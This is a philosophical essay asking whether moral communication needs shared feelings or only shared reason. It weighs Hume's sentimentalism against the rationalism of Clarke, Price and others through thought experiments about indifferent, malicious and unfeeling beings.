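# Does Moral Communication Require a Shared Moral Psychology?

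## The question and the terms it needs

Moral communication is the exchange of claims about right and wrong, as when people accuse, excuse, praise, advise, or argue over whether somebody behaved badly. Philosophers have long disagreed about what two parties must have in common for such an exchange to work. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith thought it was human nature, particularly a set of feelings that vary between people in strength but not in kind. Others think it is reason, which a being might have whatever its feelings, or the conditions under which anyone can interpret anyone else, or just a shared way of using words like "wrong". Relativists hold that moral demands apply only among those who share certain motives. Two ordinary adults probably share all of these things, so the dispute becomes pressing mainly when one party is a person with psychopathy,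 an animal, or a rational being with nothing like human emotions.

### One complaint at four levels

A man on a crowded train is standing on a woman's foot. She says, "You can see you're hurting me and you haven't moved. That's wrong. Get off." Her claim can succeed or fail with him at four levels.

He has to recognise it as a moral claim, and he fails to if he hears only a report about her foot or a reminder of railway etiquette. It is hard to say exactly what he has then missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) calls it "strikingly hard" to pin down which claims count as moral, and describes philosophers working back and forth between an intuitive sense of which claims are moral and some disputed account of what those claims have in common.

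He also has to understand her claim. He could recognize "wrong" as a moral word without understanding it, much as he could recognize a sentence as Portuguese without knowing the language. To understand her claim, he needs at least some sense of what would count for or against it and what else she would have to call wrong to be consistent. One of the main points in dispute is whether he must also have felt something like what she feels.

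He may then disagree, saying that he is doing nothing wrong because the carriage is packed and he can't move. But if she uses "wrong" for whatever hurts people and he uses it for whatever breaks the railway's rules, they are talking past each other rather than disagreeing, and both may be speaking truly. According to the encyclopedia's article, on the face of it two people disagree only if their claims contradict each other, so that each must think the other's is false. Philosophers who deny that moral claims report facts reply that people can disagree in other ways, as when one passenger wants a window open and another wants it shut, though neither has said anything false.

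Last, he may or may not be answerable to her. The philosopher Stephen Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, discusses a nearly identical case and distinguishes two ways to give the man a reason to move. She might grimace, so that he sees her pain, sympathises, and wants it to stop. Anyone in a position to relieve her would have the same reason, even if she had addressed no one. A demand gives him a different kind of reason, one that depends on her authority to make it. In accepting the demand, he must also accept that she has grounds for complaint if he stays put. Moral address means making such a demand of someone the speaker expects to understand it and answer for it, and blame is the usual example.

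A person can reach one of these levels without reaching another, and a theory may be right about one and wrong about another. Darwall imagines a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet and treats the rule against it as the weightiest reason there is, but who denies that anyone, even God, has standing to demand this of him. He recognises the woman's claim and agrees with her about what to do, but rejects the idea that he owes her an answer. Darwall concludes that the man cannot consistently think himself morally obligated, because an obligation for which one is responsible to nobody is a contradiction in terms. If Darwall is right, the man who denies that he is answerable also fails to understand part of what "morally obligated" means. If Darwall is wrong, the man understands her perfectly and rejects only a claim about authority. The example can't settle this by itself,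 because Darwall relies on a conceptual link he takes from John Stuart Mill, who thought that calling an act wrong implies that the person deserves some punishment for it, if only from his own conscience. The example is unlikely to persuade a reader who doesn't already think "wrong" implies this.

On two views described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), communication fails at other levels. David Velleman argues that different communities sort actions into different types, so straightforward disagreement between them is impossible. But he allows that they address the same basic themes of morality, which suggests that they could recognise each other's claims as moral. Carol Rovane goes further, arguing that there may be moral worlds so insulated from each other that people in one could not learn from or teach people in another, which would threaten understanding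 as well.

So "without common feelings there is no moral conversation" could mean any of four claims. Even if it is unfair to blame someone for ignoring considerations that cannot move him, it doesn't follow that he cannot understand them. Similarly, a shared vocabulary might be enough for people to recognise a moral claim but not enough to make them answerable to it.

### Evaluative faculties: degree and kind

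An agent's evaluative faculty is whatever in it produces its approvals and disapprovals. The term is meant to leave open whether this is a power of reasoning, a moral sense, or some mechanism with no human counterpart. Francis Hutcheson, an older contemporary of Hume, believed in a moral sense, which he defined as "a determination of our minds to receive amiable or disagreeable ideas of Actions" before any thought of our own advantage.

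Two agents differ in degree when they respond to the same features of acts in the same direction but with different strength. They differ in kind when one does not respond to features that move the other, or responds to them in the opposite direction.

Suppose an act spares somebody 4 units of pain and breaks a promise worth 3. Four agents judge it by adding up whatever they care about:

| Agent | What moves it | Sum | Verdict |
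|---|---|---|---|
| A | For sparing pain (weight 2), against breaking promises (weight 1) | 8 − 3 | +5 |
| B | For sparing pain (weight 1), against breaking promises (weight 3) | 4 − 9 | −5 |
| C | Symmetry only, which the act neither adds nor removes | 0 | 0 |
| D | A's weights with the signs reversed | −8 + 3 | −5 |

A and B reach opposite verdicts, but their faculties differ only in degree, since both count the spared pain in the act's favour and the broken promise against it. B and D reach exactly the same verdict, but their faculties differ in kind. B disapproves because of the broken promise, despite the spared pain, while D disapproves because of the spared pain and likes only the broken promise. Agreement in verdicts is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared faculty.

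More cases would expose the difference. If the promise is worth 1 instead of 3, A scores the act at +7, B at +1 and D at −7. In general, if an act spares *p* units of pain and breaks a promise worth *b*, A approves when *b* is less than 2*p*, B approves when *b* is less than *p*/3, and D approves when *b* is more than 2*p*. B and D therefore agree only when *b* is between *p*/3 and 2*p*, where both disapprove and A approves. This is also the only range in which A and B disagree, so an observer who saw only cases in that range would wrongly group B with D.

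The difference also affects what they can say to each other. When B reminds A of the promise, B appeals to something that already matters to A, and A may come to give it more weight. The same reminder makes D like the act better but does not move C.

These agents have older relatives. Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), grants that people vary a great deal in their concern for others, but doubts that anyone "who wears a human heart" has none. Would a man out walking, he asks, tread as willingly on the gouty toes of someone he has no quarrel with as on the pavement? In the terms of the table, the human weight on other people's pain may be small but is never zero. He sets beside this a creature "absolutely malicious and spiteful", whose sentiments are all "inverted", which is D. His illustration is Timon, the legendary hater of mankind, who embraced the young Alcibiades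 because he foresaw that Alcibiades would bring calamity on the people. An Athenian who admired Alcibiades as a future benefactor would have shared Timon's approval and nothing of what lay behind it. (Hume suspects that even Timon was mostly putting it on.)

The philosopher Shaun Nichols gives an example closer to C, which Russell Blackford discusses in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Nichols imagines rational Martians who do not condemn the torture of puppies, because they lack the emotional responses that make humans recoil from it. On this view, the Martians have made no intellectual mistake, however appalling they are.

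The arithmetic simplifies real minds, and it misleads in at least two ways. First, it draws a sharp line between differences in degree and differences in kind, even where their practical effects are nearly the same. An agent that gave other people's pain a weight of one-thousandth would differ from A only in degree, but appealing to its pity would be about as ineffective as appealing to C's. Second, the arithmetic assumes that a feature always counts in the same direction. Moral particularists deny this. They hold that whether a broken promise counts against an act, and how, may depend on everything else about the case. If they are right, an ordinary person could count promise-breaking against one act and in favor of another. Establishing a difference in kind would then require looking at the whole pattern of someone's responses rather than at any single feature.

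### Who judges, and who matters

The question whether morality concerns only human beings combines two issues. McNaughton's *The Importance of Being Human* (1991), a reply to a paper by Cora Diamond, separates them using Diamond's formula, which has two blanks: we *x*s "assess together conduct and character", so far as these affect "ourselves and our fellow *y*s". The first blank, *x*, concerns who could share a moral point of view, and whether humans could hold a real moral dialogue with other kinds of agents. The second, *y*, concerns whose treatment is a matter of moral concern.

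The two blanks can be filled differently. Most people would count a newborn baby or a dog among the *y*s, though neither can help judge anyone's conduct. A being that could judge conduct, but that nothing could harm or benefit, would be an *x* and perhaps not a *y*. Hume was asking about *x* when he worried, in a 1740 letter to Hutcheson, that a morality of sentiment "regards only human Nature & human Life". His worry doesn't imply that he excluded animals from moral concern, and McNaughton thinks the evidence is that he gave them some place in it.

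The main question is which *x* can take part in moral communication, and at which of its levels. Even a very narrow answer would leave open how anyone ought to treat those who can't take part.

### The main views in outline

Moral rationalists hold that reason can discover moral requirements and that these requirements bind every rational being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* gives the example of Samuel Clarke, who thought that denying it is wrong to kill an innocent person was as irrational as denying that three times three is nine.

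Sentimentalists hold that moral judgment rests on feeling. This can mean that feelings explain why people have moral thoughts, constitute those thoughts, help to make them true, or justify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) treats these claims as logically independent. If feelings only explain how humans arrive at their moral thoughts, an unfeeling being might arrive at the same thoughts in another way, but it could not if the thoughts consist of feelings.

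Expressivists claim that the meaning of a moral word comes from the emotions, desires or plans that its users express with it. On their view, saying "that's wrong" is closer to taking a stand against something than to describing it.

Moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of these claims are true. Many philosophers also require that the facts be independent of human minds. Rachel Cohon reads Hume as saying that moral judgments are true or false statements about which character traits please or pain human spectators. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes that position as anti-realist, but without the requirement of mind-independence it would count as a kind of realism.

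Relativists here are people who hold that a moral judgment is true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. For example, "polygamy is wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. This is a stronger claim than that societies differ deeply over morals, which an opponent of relativism can accept.

Internalists about moral motivation hold that anyone who recognises a moral obligation must have at least some motive to fulfil it, and externalists deny this. If internalists are right, agent C cannot sincerely judge that it ought to keep a promise, even if it says that it ought to. It might still understand what A and B mean when they say the same thing.

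## The case that moral language depends on shared feeling

Hume wrote in two places that moral words would convey nothing without a natural sentiment behind them. This is a stronger claim than saying that a being without human feelings would not care about right and wrong. His argument starts from the way people talk about those they dislike.

### The language of self-love and the language of morals

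In *Conclusion*, the ninth section of his *Enquiry*, Hume compares two ways a man might speak about somebody else. If he calls the other man "my enemy" or "my rival", he speaks "the language of self-love". He is describing his own relation to the man, and his hearers need not feel the same way. If he calls the man vicious, odious or depraved, he "speaks another language" and expects all his hearers to concur. To speak this way, he has to leave his private situation and choose a point of view he shares with them. On the crowded train, a bystander can accept "he's in my way" without taking sides, but a passenger who says "that's wrong" is inviting the bystander to share the disapproval.

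Hume thinks that only one kind of sentiment can support this second language. It must make the same object please or displease every hearer, and it must extend to everyone's conduct, however remote. Ambition does neither, because one man's promotion gratifies only his own ambition, and most people who have ever lived neither helped nor hindered that promotion. Hume says he excludes avarice, ambition and vanity because they lack "a proper direction", not because they are too weak. That leaves what he calls humanity, a concern for the happiness of others. Even if it were too weak "to move even a hand or finger of our body", he says, it would still produce a cool preference for what helps people over what harms them.

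Hume had earlier explained how people come to share such feelings through sympathy, by which he meant a mechanism that passes feelings between people, not pity. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, part of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, he claims that nobody has an affection "of which all others are not, in some degree, susceptible". People can't perceive another person's passion directly, so they infer it. A visitor to an operating room in 1740 would see the bandages laid out, the irons heating and the patient's anxious face, and would infer terror. The idea of terror would then grow so lively that the visitor felt terror too. Hume compares people to equally wound strings, in which the motion of one spreads to the rest. But inferring a feeling and coming to share it are separate steps, and a being might be capable of only the first.

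The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A speaker who calls someone vicious expresses a sentiment and expects the hearers to share it.
2. They can share it only if the same features of conduct move them in the same direction.
3. Every human being has some concern for the happiness of others, so human hearers differ from the speaker only in how strongly they feel and where they stand.
4. By taking up a common point of view, people can correct for those differences.
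5. Correction works on a feeling that the hearer has, or would have if closer to the case. It cannot supply a feeling that is absent or turn round one that points the other way.
6. So moral words do their work among human beings and fail with any being that lacks the feeling or has its opposite.

The fifth step is a reconstruction. Hume never states it as a general rule, but he needs something like it to conclude from human similarity that moral language has a limit.

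### The servant and Brutus

Hume introduces the common point of view to answer an objection to his theory. People sympathise more with their neighbours than with strangers, yet they esteem the same qualities "in China as in England". If esteem comes from sympathy, it should fade with distance too. He replies that the feeling does fade and that speakers allow for this in what they say. A man's diligent and faithful servant may stir warmer feelings in him than Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from histories of Rome. He doesn't conclude that the servant is more laudable, because he knows he would have admired Brutus far more up close. Similarly, people don't call a beautiful face less beautiful when they see it from twenty paces, though it gives them less pleasure.

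An example with invented numbers illustrates this correction and its limits. An observer's warmth towards a person is *k* × *c* × *m*, where *k* is the strength of the observer's concern for others, *c* is the observer's closeness to the person, and *m* is the good that the person's character tends to do. Suppose *m* is 3 for the servant and 10 for Brutus. Brutus's friend has a closeness of 0.9 to Brutus and 0.1 to the servant, while every other observer has a closeness of 0.1 to Brutus and 0.9 to the servant. Dividing the warmth by *c* corrects for distance.

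| Observer | *k* | Warmth: servant, Brutus | Corrected: servant, Brutus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The master | 1 | 2.7, 1 | 3, 10 |
| A friend of Brutus | 1 | 0.3, 9 | 3, 10 |
| A cold-hearted neighbour | 0.1 | 0.27, 0.1 | 0.3, 1 |
| An indifferent being | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A malicious being | −1 | −2.7, −1 | −3, −10 |

Once the master and Brutus's friend correct for distance, they agree whenever they compare Brutus and the servant, where they would otherwise contradict each other. The neighbour feels a tenth of what they feel but puts Brutus above the servant in the same proportion, so the difference in strength doesn't prevent agreement. The indifferent being has no feelings to correct. Correction moves the malicious being further from everyone else's view. At first it dislikes Brutus less than the servant, only because Brutus is far away, but it dislikes him more once it allows for distance.

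People can state the corrected verdict without feeling it. Hume says that experience teaches them to correct their sentiments, "or at least" their language where the sentiments are more stubborn. In *Why Utility pleases*, the fifth section of the *Enquiry*, he compares virtue in an old history book to a fixed star, which reason may know to be as bright as the sun though it gives neither light nor heat. In much ordinary moral talk, the speaker likewise feels little or nothing at the time and relies on knowing what he would feel if the case came nearer.

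Scholars disagree about what speakers correct. Most take Hume to mean that moral feelings vary with distance and that speakers adjust for this. Chamberlain, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the “Common Point of View”*, rejects this reading of the *Enquiry*. He argues that moral approval comes by habit from the type of trait. Generosity usually makes people happy, so the thought of any generous person pleases an observer to the same degree, whether that person lives in England or China, and even if he is in a dungeon where he can help no one. Only non-moral feelings such as love vary, and taking up the common point of view means voicing only the moral feelings. The servant example fits his reading, since the warmer feelings there are "love and kindness". But in the same paragraph of the *Treatise* Hume writes that "all sentiments of blame or praise are variable", and Chamberlain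 is unsure what Hume intended in that work. On the usual reading, correction is partly reasoning that an unfeeling being could copy, whereas Chamberlain's reading leaves such a being no reasoning to copy, because speakers are just voicing a feeling.

### Indifference, malice and the letter to Hutcheson

According to Hume, a man unmoved by human happiness and misery would be "equally indifferent to the images of vice and virtue". A wholly malicious creature would be "worse than indifferent". Hume applies the same idea to the good and evil gods of the Manicheans: every just or humane act would please the first and displease the second. He thinks human beings resemble the good god when interest, revenge or envy doesn't interfere. Even Nero, Hume suggests, may have been cruel out of constant fear and resentment. If he had chosen cruelty for its own sake, he would have steadily preferred his henchman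 Tigellinus to his advisers Seneca and Burrus. Absolute malice, Hume writes, "has never, perhaps, place in any human breast".

The malicious creature is an awkward example for the view that outsiders can't understand moral talk. It responds to the same features that move people, so it must notice them at least as reliably as people do. Someone who had worked out that it hates what people admire could ask it which of two candidates for office was more humane, and then appoint the one it hated. The creature will never join in a human speaker's praise, but it is hard to see what it has failed to understand.

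Hume's own claim that moral words would be unintelligible comes from a different argument, his reply to Bernard Mandeville. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Mandeville held that scheming politicians imposed the concepts of vice and virtue on people to manage them more easily. Hume answers that if nature had made no distinction between the two in the human mind, politicians could never have made words like "honourable" and "shameful" mean anything to an audience. He writes in the *Treatise* that such words would be no more intelligible than "a language perfectly unknown to us".

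This is a good reply to Mandeville, who needs to explain how the first audience understood. But Hume weakens the fifth step in the same paragraph of the *Enquiry* by conceding that education can sometimes create a new sentiment of approval or dislike "without any natural principle", as happens with superstitious practices. He could plausibly say that this works only on creatures who already approve and disapprove of something, but he doesn't argue for it there.

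While preparing the last volume of the *Treatise*, Hume quoted a passage from it in his *Letter to Francis Hutcheson, March 16, 1740*. The passage compares vice and virtue to "sounds, colours, heat and cold", which are perceptions in the mind and not qualities in objects. "Is not this laid a little too strong?" he asked. Later in the letter, he worried that a morality based on sentiment concerns only human beings. If reason determined morality, he wrote, it would be the same for all rational beings. But only experience can assure us that another being's sentiments are the same as ours, and nobody has experience of beings superior to man. This was an uncomfortable thing to tell Hutcheson, who believed in a benevolent God. Hume still printed the comparison, but he changed the "mighty advancement" he had claimed for it to a "considerable" one.

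Hume's reasoning in the letter supports a weaker conclusion than the one he feared. Without experience of superior beings, nobody can be sure whether they share human sentiments. His argument therefore shows only that we don't know whether a morality of sentiment applies beyond human beings. If an angel had human sympathies, that morality would apply to it too.

Eleven years later, Hume opened *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* by asking again whether morals are the same "to every rational intelligent being", as Hutcheson's rationalist critics held, or depend, like beauty, on the "particular fabric and constitution of the human species". He answers that reason has to establish facts, draw distinctions and trace consequences, but that the final verdict probably depends on an internal sense that nature "has made universal in the whole species".

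### The people of Fourli

This argument works only if people are in fact alike in the way the third step requires. In Hume's *A Dialogue*, a traveller called Palamedes makes the opposing case by describing a country named Fourli. Its most admired citizen, Alcheic, married his sister, killed an innocent person he was bound to protect, joined twenty or thirty others in stabbing his friend and benefactor Usbek, and hanged himself. The Fourlians thought each of these acts either unobjectionable or splendid. Palamedes then reveals that he has been describing the ancient Athenians under invented names, except that Usbek's murder is Caesar's. The narrator replies that an Athenian would see the French as a nation that prides itself on adultery and obliges friends to kill each other over a joke. Palamedes welcomes this as more evidence that custom and fashion are the chief foundation of moral judgment.

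The narrator replies that the Rhine flows north and the Rhone south, though both rise in the same mountain and are moved by the same gravity, because the ground slopes differently. An Athenian father who abandoned his newborn child would say that he loved it and thought the poverty it would inherit worse than death. A defender of duelling would say that it promotes good manners. Luxury that would ruin a Swiss might encourage industry in an Englishman. In every case, according to Hume's narrator, people praise a quality because they find it useful or agreeable, to its possessor or to others. They disagree because they hold different beliefs about the facts, live in different circumstances or weigh these four grounds for praise differently. Athenians and Frenchmen are like agents A and B in the earlier table.

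The best evidence for this is that the two sides could argue. The narrator says that clear proof of how much harm assassination does would have reformed the ancients' sentiments about it. Such proof works only on people who already count the harm against the act. A weakness of the reply is that almost any practice benefits or pleases somebody, so an ingenious defender could trace nearly any moral code to these four sources after the fact.

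Palamedes then raises the harder case of Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician and religious writer. Pascal constantly professed contempt for himself and embraced austerities "merely for their own sake, and in order to suffer as much as possible", and many people admired him for it. Hume's narrator answers that an experiment which succeeds in air will not always succeed in a vacuum, and that nobody can say what will please people under the influence of religious superstition or philosophical enthusiasm. This comes close to giving up the universal claim, because Pascal was human, and someone who approves of suffering as such differs in kind from someone who disapproves of it.

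Hume could instead have said that Pascal expected an infinite reward and so was pursuing an ordinary good by peculiar means. In that case, Pascal did not value the austerities for their own sake. If he did, Hume's own practice counts against the view that moral talk stops when people's moral psychologies differ in kind. Hume describes the "monkish virtues" of fasting, penance and self-denial accurately, gives reasons for moving them to the catalogue of vices, and plainly takes himself to disagree with those who admire them.

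### Smith and Kames: judging by one's own kind

Adam Smith argues in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that judging others requires shared feeling. On his account, to approve of someone's anger or grief is to imagine oneself in their position and find that one would feel the same. "I judge of your sight by my sight, of your ear by my ear," he writes, and he says the same of reason, resentment and love. He claims that we have no other way of judging these faculties in others.

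Like Hume, Smith doesn't require a feeling for every moral judgment. Someone who passes a stranger weeping in the street and learns that the stranger's father has just died may feel very little, perhaps because he is busy. The passer-by still approves of the grief, because he knows from experience that he would share it if he stopped to picture the loss. A being that had never grieved would have no such experience to draw on.

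Smith's comparison of resentment with sight fails if taken literally, because an optician with poor eyesight can use a chart to establish that a patient's eyesight is excellent. Smith needs resentment to be different, so that no chart could show how much anger an insult deserves. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what insults deserve, and the comparison with the senses doesn't support it.

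Smith's measure can also lead people to attribute feelings to someone who doesn't have them. He observes that people pity a man who has lost his reason even while he laughs and sings, and pity the dead for lying in a cold grave. In both cases they respond to what they would feel in that situation, which the person they pity does not feel. Anyone who judged a very different kind of mind this way would risk the same mistake and might not notice it.

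In *Elements of Criticism* (1762), Henry Home, Lord Kames, a judge and an older friend of Hume's, held that people are naturally convinced that each species, including their own, has a common nature to which its members ought to conform. They see a marked departure from that nature as a defect. Kames used this to explain why people call tastes right or wrong, in morals as in the arts, rather than merely different.

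By this standard, people can call a man without pity defective as a human being, much as a three-legged horse is defective as a horse, even if nothing they say to him has any effect. A pitiless creature from a pitiless species would fit the nature of its species, so Kames's standard would give no ground for complaint against it. But it is hard to see why anyone ought to resemble the rest of their species. If most human beings became cruel over the next thousand years, the few who remained kind would be the defective ones, unless Kames could show that the common nature of a species is more than the traits most of its members share. He relied on a conviction that human nature is invariable as well as right, and so assumed that such a change could not happen.

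### What a blind person knows about red

Hume's comparison of vice with colour suggests a way to test his claim that an indifferent being couldn't understand moral language. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he held that ideas are copies of earlier sensations and feelings, so a blind man has no notion of colours. He then said that a man of mild manners can form no idea of settled cruelty, and that a selfish person cannot easily conceive the heights of friendship. If he is right, an indifferent being has no idea of moral disapproval, so the word "vicious" cannot call one up. This is the best support he offers for his claim, but it depends on a very demanding theory of what it takes to understand a word.

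A person blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes and British letter boxes are red, that red is closer to orange than to green, and that drivers stop at a red light. She can draw inferences from these facts and catch a sighted friend in a contradiction. But she has never seen red, and without help she can't tell whether an unfamiliar object is red. It would be strange to say she doesn't understand the sentence "the letter box is red", though she misses something about red that the sighted know.

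An indifferent being could learn as much about "vicious". It might even do better than she does with new cases, because it could apply Hume's own test, by which a quality is a virtue if it is useful or agreeable to its possessor or to others. In the *Enquiry*, Hume gives reason the task of discovering which qualities are useful, and the being could learn what people find agreeable by watching them. In the numerical example, it could know *m* for the servant and for Brutus and rank them correctly with a *k* of zero. Hume himself separates the list of virtues from the explanation of why people approve of them. He says his account of personal merit would stand even if his theory of humanity and sympathy were false.

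Palamedes, Hume's traveller, had to learn the Fourlian vocabulary in two stages, first what the words meant and then what praise or blame went with them. After the first stage, he told a man how another had described him, thinking the description was kind, and turned their quarrel into a permanent breach. His full set of human feelings didn't prevent the mistake. He learned from the man's reaction that the words were an insult, and an indifferent being could learn it in the same way.

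Hume's argument against Mandeville concerns a whole species without moral sentiments, so it doesn't rule out one person without them learning moral language from others. If no one had ever approved or disapproved of anything, there might be no moral language to learn. Similarly, a nation in which everyone had always been blind would probably never have invented colour words, and no ruler could have taught them by decree. But a single blind child among sighted people learns them without much trouble.

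Another difficulty is that Hume requires so little feeling. For him, a concern too weak to move a finger is enough to make someone a full participant in moral talk. It is hard to see how so faint a preference could help a person *comprehend* moral terms better than the indifferent being, who can learn the list of virtues. The preference does give the person a reason to care about the answer to a moral question. Hume remarks that if people judged only from self-interest, the question "What is that to me?" would turn almost every conversation about character to ridicule, and the indifferent being can always ask it. When Hume sets out the case for sentiment at the start of the *Enquiry*, he says that without warm feelings for virtue and against vice, morality would be "no longer a practical study". This is more modest than claiming that moral words would convey nothing, and his arguments support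 it better.

A defender of Hume can still reply that the outsider only reports what human beings think. The blind woman relies on the sighted when she says that the letter box is red, and if they all changed their minds, she would have no basis of her own for disagreeing. An indifferent being that called torture wrong would be in the same position. It could correct people's facts and point out that they had praised in Brutus what they condemned in a neighbour, but it could not make a moral judgment of its own. On this reply, someone can recognise and understand a moral claim without shared feeling, but needs shared feeling to disagree with one independently. Whether that is so depends on whether a moral judgment has to express a feeling, the first step of the argument, which rationalists reject.

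### Lewis and Wiggins on who "we" are

Modern philosophers who agree with Hume that value depends on how people respond have had to say whose responses count. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), the American philosopher David Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing.

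Lewis uses "we" to mean the speaker and others relevantly like the speaker, and he leaves open how many people that includes. If all human beings would value the same things under ideal conditions, "we" can include all of them and the relativity does no harm. But when a human talks to a being that would value quite different things, "we" refers to a different group depending on who is speaking, just as "here" refers to a different place for each person on a phone call. A human who says "kindness is good" and a Martian who says "kindness is not good" could then both be right, because their claims would not contradict each other. This limits how far they can disagree, but each could still work out what the other meant, and even whether it was true.

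The English philosopher David Wiggins gave a different account in *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987). He held that some properties and responses must be understood in terms of each other. Funny things are those that merit amusement, and amusement is the response they merit. He thought this circularity was harmless because people don't need a definition to get started. They already laugh at some things, argue about whether others are really funny, and over time refine both their sense of humour and their idea of what deserves it. He thought moral words work in much the same way.

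Wiggins holds that a response can be peculiar to humans even though the property it responds to is not relative to humans. Only creatures with something like human eyes would take an interest in colour, but a letter box is red, not just red for humans. So a being without human moral responses would be missing something that is there, whereas on Lewis's account it might be talking correctly about something else. The outsider is also worse off on Wiggins's account than on Hume's. If the only way to pick out what is cruel is to start from cases that deserve a certain kind of horror, the outsider can't identify cruelty using a list of useful and agreeable qualities. It would copy human verdicts on familiar acts and misjudge new ones. How badly depends on whether the acts that people call cruel have anything in common that it could learn to spot without the horror, and neither philosopher's theory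 settles that.

Wiggins (2008), in *Solidarity and the Root of the Ethical*, also doubts that Hume's faint benevolence is enough of a shared feeling. He cites the members of the French revolutionary Convention, who in Chateaubriand's sarcastic description wept fondly over children's games and had their neighbours beheaded for the greater happiness of mankind. Wiggins thinks that they had benevolence but lacked something equally basic, the horror people feel at the slaughter of the innocent, which no sum of benefits to others can cancel. If this horror is separate from benevolence, two parties could both care about human happiness and still differ in kind, because only one of them feels it. The other would treat an appeal on behalf of a person about to die as a single item in a total.

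Wiggins adds recognition to Hume's picture. He borrows the French philosopher Simone Weil's observation that stepping aside for a passer-by is different from stepping aside to avoid a billboard. He says that when we meet another person we recognise, before any reflection, a being who will try to make sense of us in turn, with broadly similar expectations and a similar readiness to return good or ill. Much of that description could fit a rational creature with no pity. But Wiggins describes the recognition as a response to the human form, and he treats it as the basis of what any human being owes to any other.

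## The case that reason alone is enough

Rationalists were attacking the idea that morality rests on feeling well before Hume wrote to Hutcheson that such a morality might apply only to human beings. They objected that our feelings could have been different, while right and wrong could not have been. If they are right, sharing reason is enough for two minds to share a morality.

### A contrary moral sense

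Hutcheson compared moral approval with taste. He held that as long as we believe an act came from kindness, we can no more stop approving of it than we can make honey taste bitter. But a God who decided how honey tastes could have decided otherwise. Could he also have made us enjoy cruelty and recoil from kindness, and would cruelty then have been right?

Gilbert Burnet raised a related doubt in letters to the *London Journal* in 1725. Boeker (2022) recounts in *Hutcheson and his Critics and Opponents on the Moral Sense* that Burnet wanted a further test of whether his moral sense was right, and could not enjoy its pleasures without "a secret uneasiness" until he had one. John Balguy, an English clergyman, argued in *The Foundation of Moral Goodness* (1728) that if virtue rests on instincts, it is arbitrary, because God could have given us the opposite instincts and could still reverse the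 ones we have. Richard Price, a Welsh minister, objected in *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758) that Hutcheson had turned right and wrong into effects that actions have on us, which leaves the actions themselves neither right nor wrong.

Samuel Clarke had already used this kind of argument against Thomas Hobbes. If nothing is good or evil before there are laws, Clarke wrote, no law can be better than its opposite, and lawmakers have no reason to choose one over the other. Similarly, if nothing is good or evil before God gives people a moral sense, God has no moral reason to give them ours instead of the opposite one.

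Hutcheson conceded in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725) that God could have given people a contrary sense, but argued that a benevolent God would not. People with such a sense would still want to be happy, and they would notice that peace and mutual help serve everyone's happiness best. Yet they would feel ashamed of every helpful act, so the man on the train would get off the woman's foot to avoid a scuffle and then despise himself for it.

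This explains why a kind creator would give people the moral sense they have, but it doesn't answer Balguy, because it leaves open what makes a kind creator better than a cruel one. If the answer is only that our moral sense approves of kindness, a cruel creator could have won the same approval by giving us the opposite sense. In *Illustrations on the Moral Sense* (1728), Hutcheson refused to look for a further standard. He wrote that nobody calls the sense of taste sweet or bitter, and that it is just as confused to call the moral sense morally good or evil. His position is consistent, but it implies that two peoples with opposite moral senses would have nothing to argue about once they agreed on the facts.

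He had a better reply to Burnet's worry about mistakes. He said that reason corrects the moral sense as it corrects eyesight, and nobody concludes from the correction of eyesight that our idea of colour comes from reason. Liberty Fund's *Hutcheson and the Passions* gives the example of someone who takes a malicious person to be benevolent. The observer approves of the benevolence he thinks he sees, so new facts can correct his judgment without changing his moral sense.

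### Clarke's comparison with arithmetic

Clarke thought that things stand in necessary relations to one another, as numbers do, and that these relations make some ways of treating a thing fitting and others not. He likened denying that killing the innocent is wrong to denying that three times three is nine. He also thought it fitter in itself for people to promote the welfare of all than to plot the ruin of all. He held that any intelligent being can see this, and he expected God to act on it too.

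Catharine Trotter Cockburn, who defended a similar view in the 1740s, argued that God chooses which creatures to make, but once he has given them a certain nature, he cannot also choose what is fitting for them. So duties can vary with the creature affected, while the truth about those duties is the same for every judge. For example, it is cruel to hold a kitten under water but not a goldfish, and an angel could work that out as well as a human could.

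Clarke also argued from fairness. If I judge it reasonable for you to do something for me, I must judge it reasonable for me to do the same for you in the same situation. If the man on the train thinks it unreasonable for other people to stand on his foot but sees nothing unreasonable in standing on hers, he contradicts himself. But the argument works only on someone who makes that first judgment. A man who dislikes having his foot stood on, but doesn't think it unreasonable, does not contradict himself by standing on hers.

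Hutcheson doubted that "fitness" meant anything without a moral sense. As Boeker explains, he pointed out that compassion is fit for making people happy and unfit for making them miserable, so fitness for an end cannot distinguish right from wrong until someone says which ends are good. An ultimate end is not fit *for* anything further. Hutcheson said that if calling it fit expresses a simple idea, that idea must come from some sense. Appealing to truth would not help either, since "robbery disturbs society" is as true as any statement about the benefits of protecting property.

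Price answered the point about simple ideas by arguing that the understanding supplies some of them itself. One is the idea of a cause, since the senses show only one event following another. He thought "right" was another such idea, impossible to define and grasped by the understanding. On this view, Hutcheson can't conclude that an idea comes from a sense just because it is simple. But if someone reports that he has no idea of "right", Price can do little except ask him to look again.

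Two merchants who disagree about a bill can settle the matter by doing the arithmetic again, whatever either of them feels. Clarke had no comparable way to settle disputes about fitness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he offered the nearly universal agreement that killing the innocent is wrong as evidence that its wrongness is self-evident to reason. But people have human feelings as well as reason, so their agreement is equally good evidence for Hutcheson's view. Clarke needed the testimony of a being with reason but no human feelings, and he had no access to one.

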